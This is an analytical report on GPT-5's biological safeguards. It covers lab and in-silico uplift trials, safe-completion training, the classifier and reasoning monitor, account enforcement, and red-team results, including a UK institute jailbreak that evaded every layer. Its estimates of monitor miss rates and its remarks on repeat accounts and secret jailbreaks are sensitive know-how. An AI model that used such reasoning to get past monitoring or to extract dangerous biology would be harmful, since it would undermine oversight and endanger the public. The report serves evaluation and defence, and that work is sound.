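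So few people completed the core tasks that a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete them. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

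The other results suggest that AI gave some help. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where more of the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, at 80% against 63% (p = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons and the researchers did not correct for that. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

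After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result would have had if more people had succeeded. It is still the best available estimate of how much models of that period helped novices with lab work. The models probably helped modestly, and probably did not make success three times as likely.

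The participants' records help explain why the benefit was not larger. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a novice to show what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

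In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both groups' success rates and the benefit of AI, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their error is a reason to be careful about inferring danger from benchmark scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the same forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit.

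The trial does not directly measure the risk of an attack. Real weapons work would be harder in some ways. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. The harmless virus is also generally easier to make than influenza. But an attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, study at home and get help from other people, all of which the trial ruled out. OpenAI's definition of a novice also covers people with a basic technical background, some of whom would be more skilled than these participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

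### Studies that found more help

Trials of novices working at a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and design tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding and design tasks, each under only one of these conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

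Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a somewhat smaller factor. On SecureBio's virology test, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. On its human pathogens test, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Of the three benchmarks for which the paper gives separate scores for all these groups, experts stayed ahead only on molecular biology.

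These results can be reconciled with those of the laboratory trial. When the task is to answer a question, the model can do nearly all the work and the novice only has to pass the answer on, though novices often failed to do even that. On molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the models by themselves scored 49.2%. If novices score only about half as well as the models when they just have to write down an answer, they may well fall further short when they have to act on it. AI also gave no benefit on a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding that paper.

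Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it counts everyone who didn't mention a problem, whether or not they had one. The models also seldom refuse questions of this type, as SecureBio found with gpt-5-thinking. Answering such questions falls short of planning an attack, and the main models in the study were released before GPT-5 and its safeguards.

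The British government tested a task closer to the work an attacker would do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, the step of obtaining live virus from genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute did not publish the success rates, but if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The institute also carried out some of the AI-generated procedures in a laboratory to check that its scoring identified feasible ones.

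This is strong evidence that AI helps non-experts with planning, but it doesn't show that they could carry out their plans. On that question, the UK AI Security Institute reports only that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in internal studies, and that those who used the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give the number of participants or a comparison group's success rate. The link between use and success may also arise because more determined people both use the model more and succeed more often. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success at cell culture, although the data were also compatible with a substantial link.

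### What the trials imply for the August 2025 decision

OpenAI was right that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices, and later trials have not contradicted this. No published trial shows a mid-2025 model enabling novices to make a biological weapon. The only large trial with real laboratory work found at most a modest benefit from models that scored about as well as gpt-5-thinking on biology tests.

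The precautionary High designation was nevertheless reasonable. The laboratory results are consistent with AI having more than doubled a novice's chance of success, and the benefit for planning was larger still. The specialists also worried about the rare person who is both persistent and unusually able, and a trial of ordinary students provides little evidence about such a person. It is still unclear whether gpt-5-thinking met the High threshold, because the wording is too vague to determine whether a 1.4-fold improvement at individual tasks qualifies.

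OpenAI could have learned more by August about how much GPT-5 could help a novice. A laboratory trial on GPT-5 itself would have delayed the release by months, though OpenAI had some involvement in a trial that was already running. Hong and colleagues thank three of its employees, among many others, for helping to design and operate it. A written trial with a helpful-only model would have been much quicker, since OpenAI already had the quizzes, the grading rubrics and a vendor that could recruit people. Anthropic had done something similar before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, its novice trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. Those trials were very small, but they measured how much the model could help. OpenAI's trial tested a product with safeguards in place,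 so the company made its decision about GPT-5 without any published measurement of what a novice could do with the unprotected model.

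## How the biological safeguards worked

ChatGPT users received a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to withhold dangerous detail, rather than the unrestricted model. Two other AI models checked its answers, and staff could review and ban accounts. A user who asks why a virus has stopped growing in a cell culture and how to fix the procedure might be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon.

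### The attack OpenAI prepared for

OpenAI built its threat model, an analysis of who might attack and how, for ChatGPT agent and reused it for GPT-5. It covers two routes to harm. In the first, which the High threshold is based on, a novice gets help with a known biological threat. In the second, an expert gets help to create, modify or deploy such a threat. The specialists OpenAI consulted considered the second route worrying enough for the company to address before launch.

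OpenAI worked with those specialists to list dozens of techniques an attacker might use with a respiratory virus and to identify the critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay the attacker, many kinds of attacker have to take it, and AI could do much of the work. OpenAI concluded from this analysis that an attack would take weeks or months of using the model.

Much of the design depends on the conclusion that misuse would take a long campaign, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice it. That conclusion is more convincing for novices than for experts. A trained virologist who is stuck on one step may need only a few good answers, yet OpenAI gives the same time span for both groups.

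The threat model also produced a taxonomy, a set of categories for biological content:

- Biological weaponization is help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone to do the laboratory work.

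OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For example, a user whose virus culture is failing could get an explanation of how viruses grow in cells, which is low-risk, but detailed advice on fixing the procedure would probably be high-risk.

### Training the model to judge its answer

OpenAI had trained o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so its response depended too much on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks electrically from a distance. o3 answered the question in full when it was phrased in neutral engineering language, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

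For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method based on the content of the model's answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. The user's intent still matters, but only if they state a wish to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even information it would otherwise provide. When asked a neutral question about fireworks, GPT-5 declined to give figures and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

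The training has two stages. First, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. Reinforcement learning follows, in which one grader scores each answer's helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

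*r = h × s*

The reward is the product of a helpfulness score, *h*, and a safety score, *s*. In an example with invented scores, complete instructions for something dangerous might get *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives could get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to answer that way.

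Multiplying helpfulness by safety does not impose a strict constraint, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.9, which breaks the policy slightly, would score 0.81, more than the fully safe explanation. Serious violations still score zero, but the formula rewards answers close to the limit, which in biology lies between general explanation and practical advice.

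To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models also differ in many other ways, the researchers trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk more helpful, by about half a point on a four-point scale, but no safer. On the same prompts, gpt-5-thinking was substantially safer than o3, so some other change between those two models may explain the safety improvement in biology.

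Safe-completions seem to make the remaining failures milder. An AI grader rated 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### The classifier and the monitor

OpenAI supplements the model's training with two automated checks. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model, the monitor, identifies which category of the taxonomy the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. The system examines the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. If gpt-5-thinking gave the user detailed help with the virus culture, the monitor should recognise the content as high-risk and block it.

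Using two models saves computation because the monitor, which needs more of it, runs only on conversations the classifier flags as biology. The monitor never checks anything the classifier misses, so OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, accepting that it would also flag many conversations about other subjects.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking's training | Difficult prompts by biologists attacking the safeguards | 92.1% of answers safe (o3: 82.9%) |
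| gpt-5-thinking's training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 95.7% of answers safe (o3: 89.9%) |
| Topic classifier | Content resembling real use | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

Recall is the share of relevant content that a detector catches. The monitor missed about one in six dangerous examples. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and about a third of the monitor's alarms on this test were false. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall, accepting that the monitor would sometimes block harmless questions.

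The precision figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends on how common dangerous content is. If 100 out of a million biology answers were dangerous, and a monitor caught 84 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. OpenAI did not publish the share of harmless biology answers that its monitor flags. That number would show how much legitimate science the system blocks and how many false alarms its reviewers must handle.

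### How often a dangerous answer gets through

The published figures allow a rough estimate for the automated layers together. On the biologists' difficult prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. The classifier and monitor together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, of dangerous answers and miss about 19.6%. If the failures are independent, the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer the user can read is

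0.079 × 0.196 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

That is roughly one prompt in 65. For the prompts resembling real use, the same calculation gives about 0.8%.

The weakest assumption is that the model and the monitor fail independently. A disguised request that gets past gpt-5-thinking may also lead to an answer that the monitor doesn't flag. Both follow the same taxonomy, so neither will stop dangerous content that the taxonomy classes as low-risk. An attacker would also look for wording that defeats both. In the worst case, the monitor would miss every unsafe answer and the rate would be the full 7.9%. Whether the classifier and monitor miss the same content matters much less, because it would only move the estimate between about 1.3% and 1.6%.

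The 1.5% figure looks too high for other reasons. OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases and on successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so it probably does better on plainly dangerous answers. The classifier's recall figure covers all kinds of biology, and instructions for growing a virus should be easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of a gene. Many unsafe answers are also only mildly harmful; Yuan and colleagues found that 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful. If the same share held for unsafe answers to these prompts, only about 1.2% of the prompts would produce a moderately or highly harmful answer, even before any monitoring.

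The test is too easy, however, because OpenAI took the difficult prompts from an earlier campaign against ChatGPT agent and replayed them on gpt-5-thinking. A real attacker would study the new model and change tactics after each refusal.

The estimate also covers only a single prompt, and an attacker can try again. At 1.5% per attempt, an attacker would get an unsafe answer after about 65 tries on average. But the system catches about 80% of unsafe answers, so it would also have blocked about four for each one that got through. Someone who needed 20 unsafe answers would trigger around 80 blocks, which should draw attention to the account. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works repeatedly without triggering blocks, and testers looked for one before the release.

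Two months before the release, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios that detecting and preventing such misuse required "near perfection," and that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. The automated layers did not reach this level on the difficult prompts. Heidecke expected human monitoring and enforcement to stop harmful uses that automated detection missed, so OpenAI's case depended on the account reviews.

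### Reviews, bans and the police

A blocked answer triggers automated review of the user's activity, followed by human review if necessary, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Experts on biological threats take part in the review. OpenAI can ban the user and, in extreme cases, notify the police. The company also says it has measures against people who return after a ban or use several accounts.

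Enforcement is the only layer aimed at the long campaign in the threat model, because a reviewer can look at what a person has asked over several weeks, while the monitor sorts individual answers. OpenAI describes enforcement as a backup to its main approach, which is preventing dangerous content from appearing. Teran, a consultant at the biosecurity programme of the nonprofit NTI, overstates the role of patterns in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which praises OpenAI for focusing on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. Teran also asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user, and the company had not published an answer.

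The only published test of enforcement dates from the work on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI ran two days of its red teamers' conversations through the review process. Every active red teamer entered the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff reviewed and banned them all. The result shows that the process works against people who attack the system intensively, but someone who asked two careful questions a week would leave much less evidence. OpenAI did not say how many accounts the test included or how long the bans took.

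If someone finds a weakness after release, a rapid remediation team confirms it, patches the automated systems and decides whether the model needs retraining. The team watches social media and ChatGPT traffic for new jailbreaks, and OpenAI also pays selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in biology. These measures let OpenAI repair the system quickly once it learns of a problem, but a careful attacker would keep a working method secret.

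### Developers and approved scientists

GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology that developers could use through the API. A developer's app may have thousands of users, but OpenAI sees only the developer's account. OpenAI therefore introduced the safety_identifier, a code the developer attaches to each request to identify the end user who sent it. OpenAI can then block that user without shutting down the whole app.

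The identifier is optional, although OpenAI can recommend it after repeated harmful requests and may withdraw access from developers who refuse to use it. OpenAI says in its current developer documentation that an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning, and loses access to GPT-5, usually after seven days, if the requests continue. Seven days is short compared with a campaign lasting months, but it may be too long to stop an expert who needs only a few answers.

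OpenAI can hold back an answer to a suspicious user until the monitor has checked it. In other cases the monitor checks the answer as it appears, so the user may have read part of it before the monitor interrupts it. OpenAI leaves it to developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. For people who aren't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code that identifies only the current session, so the same person could get a new code by starting a new session.

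The safeguards also obstruct legitimate researchers. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme for vetted organisations in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. Only researchers at these organisations would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, such as why a virologist's culture is failing, and weaponization requests would remain blocked even for them.

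### From ChatGPT agent to free accounts

GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not retest their accuracy, and the figures it published for GPT-5 come from the tests for ChatGPT agent. This is partly justified, because both components read text and a dangerous instruction is dangerous whichever model writes it.

GPT-5's new safe-completions training changed the text the monitor has to judge by producing more partial answers, which give general guidance but stop short of instructions. These answers are close to the boundary between high-risk and low-risk content, where OpenAI had chosen many of its hardest test cases. Running the monitor on a sample of GPT-5's own answers would have shown whether it was still accurate. Red teamers attacked gpt-5-thinking with a prototype of the monitoring system running, but such attacks don't measure recall, the share of high-risk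 content that the monitor catches.

OpenAI says the monitoring system checks all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI makes no such statement about gpt-5-main, which answers most ChatGPT questions, or about gpt-5-main-mini. It is therefore unclear from the published description whether the system checks the answer when the router sends a biology question to gpt-5-main.

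The monitoring may also have covered GPT-5's fast models. In June 2025, OpenAI said it had monitors on every product that used its frontier models, and that early versions of the safeguards already protected o3. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the fast models received safe-completion training too. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI did not treat a fast ChatGPT model as High capability in biology until May 2026. Even that later model scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, one of the laboratory tests used for GPT-5. Leaving the fast models out of the stated coverage was therefore probably less serious than leaving out gpt-5-thinking would have been.

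OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT agent only to paying subscribers, whereas anyone could use GPT-5 for free. The monitor should miss about the same proportion of similar answers however many people use ChatGPT, but more users make more attempts, so more dangerous answers get through and there are more false alarms. OpenAI can add computers so that its software handles more traffic, but expert reviewers are harder to add. OpenAI did not publish how many cases the reviewers could handle.

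Free users also lose less when they are banned. A banned subscriber loses a paid service, and their payment details may help OpenAI recognise them later. A free user can start again without a payment card. Usage limits slow down someone with a single free account, but they give an attacker another reason to open several. OpenAI's threat model lists multiple accounts and returning users as weaknesses to guard against, but the company published no test of whether its measures worked against them.

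A case unrelated to biology shows how this can fail. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, and staff reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. CP24 (2026) reported that the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that the attacker had used a second account, which the company's system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary added that OpenAI would have referred the first account to the police under its revised rules.

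This user came back unnoticed after automated detection, human review and a ban. One case cannot show how often banned users return, and OpenAI may watch biology more closely than other violent content. But the argument that OpenAI will catch a biological attacker over weeks or months depends on OpenAI linking the attacker's successive accounts.

OpenAI later made its automated checks take a user's history into account. OpenAI says that by mid-2026, an account with many recent requests that looked risky in biology or hacking could temporarily face extra checks on all its requests to the newer GPT-5.6 models. This makes slow probing from one account harder, but a person who spreads the questions over several accounts may never trigger the extra checks on any of them.

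## What happened when testers attacked the safeguards

Outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 before its release. According to the system card, that total covers every subject they worked on, including violent attacks and prompt injection. For biology, OpenAI gives hours for only two campaigns, totaling about 460 hours. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) later presented the 5,000 hours as testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. The system card's broader description is probably right, since it lists the subjects.

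A tester can get a dangerous answer out of the model and still fail against the whole system, because the monitor may block the answer before anyone sees it. Most of the successful attacks on GPT-5 were partial in this way.

| Who attacked | Effort | Got past the model's training | Got past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists, through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of them practically useful | None, according to OpenAI |
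| Gray Swan's contestants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes | None in a sample of 60 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | One general technique | One possible attack, with much worse answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not published | Several, with no loss of quality | One |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Comparisons with o3

Two further campaigns compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor. In one, people who had doctorates or were studying for them tried to get help with biological weapons from both models and judged which was safer. The design resembled OpenAI's campaign on violent attacks, in which testers saw the two models' answers side by side without knowing which was which. The biological weapons testers rated gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. About 200 independent judgements would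 give an interval that wide. The advantage is probably real but could be slight.

OpenAI reports an effect size, Cohen's h, of 0.40. This statistic measures the distance between two proportions, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. OpenAI compared 60% with 40%, which is o3's share of the same judgements. If the models had been equally safe, each would have won half the time, and the distance between 60% and 50% is only 0.20.

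In the other campaign, each tester worked with a single model and tried to get the highest possible score on ten rubrics (scoring guides) for bioweapons questions. gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored similarly, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. On the fixed set of biologists' prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as o3. The smaller gap in this campaign suggests that some of the improvement disappears when people can rephrase a request until it works, although the rubrics measure how much information a model disclosed, not how often its answers broke the rules.

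Neither comparison could show that the safeguards were good enough for a High model, because OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High. Microsoft's red team also compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. It tested for many harms, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found gpt-5-thinking highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked, but they took a lot of effort and mostly produced material of moderate severity. OpenAI did not publish separate biology figures from Microsoft's tests.

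### Nineteen biologists and an open contest

OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack the model through the API for ten days. Half had substantial experience attacking earlier OpenAI models this way, and OpenAI picked the others for their background in computational biology. They shared a Slack channel and built on each other's discoveries, as an organised group of attackers might. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. Most reports included some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three, or one for every 127 hours of work, to be specific and actionable enough to help someone develop a weapon.

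OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three answers, but three out of three is weak evidence. The monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous examples in OpenAI's test, and a monitor with that catch rate would catch three out of three about 59% of the time. The words "would have" suggest that OpenAI checked the answers against the monitor afterwards, even though it says a prototype of the monitoring system was running during its bioweapons campaigns. If the answers reached the testers, the testers had no reason to look for a way around the monitor.

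The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* describes a similar exercise on ChatGPT agent. Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates sent in 179 submissions, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. OpenAI published no count of this kind for GPT-5.

The largest set of attacks came through a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan, where contestants targeted gpt-5-thinking using the same ten rubrics. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted these into six kinds and examined ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two had been wrongly graded as successes.

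How reassuring this is depends on whether the 58 answers were independent. If they were, a perfect record would mean, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses no more than about 5% of such answers. But they came from only six kinds of jailbreak. If the monitor catches either all the answers from a given method or none of them, the record is closer to six out of six, which is compatible with missing as many as 39% of methods. The right upper limit is probably somewhere between these figures.

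### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate of about 1% per attempt sounds low, but nothing limits an attacker to one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459. A patient person could make 459 attempts in a few days.

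In practice the attempts aren't independent. The rate is an average over skilled and unskilled people, and over attempts before and after someone found a method that works. A person who has found a universal jailbreak may succeed nearly every time, while someone who keeps repeating a bad idea may never succeed. Gray Swan's figure also measures only how often contestants got past the model's training, so it overstates how many dangerous answers a user would have received.

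An attacker's real limit is how many attempts they can make before OpenAI shuts them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

If the attacker opens ten accounts and OpenAI doesn't link them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. How quickly OpenAI bans accounts and how well it recognises returning users therefore matter as much as the success rate. OpenAI reports that the system blocked Gray Swan's contestants once every four messages on average, often enough to make an attacker conspicuous, but it doesn't say how many blocks lead to a ban.

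### FAR.AI's partial breaks

The research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API, twice as long as it had spent on ChatGPT agent. It found one general-purpose technique that got past some of the layers of safeguards and would have extracted some information, though OpenAI says using it would have triggered enforcement. It also found a possible way around the monitoring system, but this made the answers substantially worse. No attack both evaded every layer and produced good answers.

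FAR.AI thought that parts of the defence, including the monitor, improved on earlier systems. In its earlier test of ChatGPT agent, it had warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. The GPT-5 campaigns suggest a similar dependence. Biologists, contestants and specialists all got past the model's training, and in nearly every case OpenAI responded that the monitor had stopped the answer or would have.

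OpenAI wrote that it was working on some of the weaknesses FAR.AI found and would strengthen the system after release. It says its discussion of remaining risks describes any weaknesses it had not addressed. That discussion has four general items, three of which repeat the ChatGPT agent card almost word for word. The fourth is the difficulty of telling a malicious developer from a malicious customer of that developer. OpenAI had good reason not to publish details of an unfixed weakness, but outsiders cannot tell from this list which of FAR.AI's findings were still unfixed at launch.

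### The jailbreak that got past every layer

The UK AI Security Institute had more time and better access than the other testers. It began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitor's chain of thought, where they could read why the monitor had passed or flagged an answer. It also turned off account bans, and it switched off some safeguards so the testers could test others separately.

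The testing started on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards. The institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported in the agent's system card that it had patched all seven.

The institute found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the output from all but one, which evaded every layer of the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its release-day system card that this jailbreak "is being patched".

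The government testers had a working jailbreak that got past all of the safeguards, and by OpenAI's own wording, the fix was unfinished when it published the system card. This is the most important result from the red teaming because it contradicts OpenAI's main claim about the safeguards, which was that with them in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". OpenAI did not say how many dangerous questions the jailbreak worked on or how long it took to build.

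OpenAI also hasn't published the date of the fix. Its September account describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute. OpenAI responded by retraining classifiers, correcting how it enforced its policies and closing gaps in the product's configuration that had let harmful content in or out unmoderated. It also tested the monitor against a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks and improved it. That set may well have included the jailbreak that got past every layer, but OpenAI does not identify it.

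### Whether OpenAI would have caught its maker

OpenAI replied that building the jailbreak would in practice have raised "numerous flags" and eventually led to a ban. OpenAI says the institute broadly agrees and considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration, when finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags.

The institute's privileged access also supports the reply. An ordinary attacker can't read the monitor's reasoning or OpenAI's internal policy, and would probably need many more attempts to find the same vulnerability. The argument is fairly strong when the attacker is one person working from one account.

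OpenAI's claim that attackers would "eventually" be banned is still a prediction. The institute tested with bans switched off, so nobody could observe how many flags its testers would have raised before losing access. OpenAI's published evidence that bans work is the two-day exercise on ChatGPT agent, in which every active tester was sending hostile requests. OpenAI hasn't said whether "eventually" means after an hour or after a month.

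A larger problem is that developing a jailbreak triggers flags, but using a finished one that evades every layer to cause harm triggers no blocks. Someone could develop it on disposable accounts, lose them all, and then use it from a new account or give it to another person with a clean record. They might not even need to develop it on the same model, since the institute's seven earlier attacks carried over from o3 to ChatGPT agent.

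OpenAI could still catch the user later, for example by reviewing old conversations after it learns of the jailbreak. This would be difficult with some business customers that use the API, because OpenAI has agreed to screen the model's answers without keeping them. If the monitor missed an answer, OpenAI would have no text to review.

Under OpenAI's framework, catching misuse in time is an acceptable alternative to preventing it, so the jailbreak did not automatically rule out a release. But the case for release then depended more on account enforcement, the layer for which OpenAI published the least evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who look for them may be banned, and it expected to learn of "publicly discovered jailbreaks" through its bounty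 and rapid repair programmes. These reasons are weakest for a skilled attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret.

### The American institute's findings

The US institute, CAISI, received early access to gpt-5-thinking under a newly signed agreement. OpenAI published no results from CAISI's tests of the biological safeguards, only findings about the computer security of ChatGPT agent.

CAISI found two software flaws in the agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

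OpenAI deserves credit for that quick repair. The case also gives reason for caution about how OpenAI reported the biology campaigns, where it treated a bypass of one or two layers as a limited problem. Two weaknesses that each look harmless can work together, and an attacker with several partial bypasses has a reason to try combining them.

### Bounties with secret results

OpenAI also offered money for jailbreaks. It opened a reward programme for ChatGPT agent on 17 July (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025) and later announced one for GPT-5 (*GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). Vetted researchers could win $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts could win $10,000.

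Testing began on 16 September, 40 days after the release, so the bounty could not inform the decision to launch. The rules suited the threat well in one respect, because they rewarded a finished jailbreak that runs silently from a new chat, which is what an attacker would want after building one.

Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. OpenAI hasn't announced whether anyone won. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a later bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but again reported no results. The higher reward might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted more people to look for them. Without results, the bounty provides no public evidence for or against GPT-5's safeguards.

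### Universal jailbreaks in every system

In its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, named GPT-5 among its recent projects, so the finding covers at least one version of GPT-5. It does not show that a jailbreak still worked after OpenAI's repairs.

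The institute also found that safeguards had improved. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biology in one leading system, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute doesn't name either system. The attack on the older one was already public, while the newer one required a new method. Davies attributes such gains mainly to companies' investment in extra classifiers and training, since more capable models are only slightly harder to break. In one model, the biological safeguards took about five hours to break, while those for other harmful subjects took about 10 minutes.

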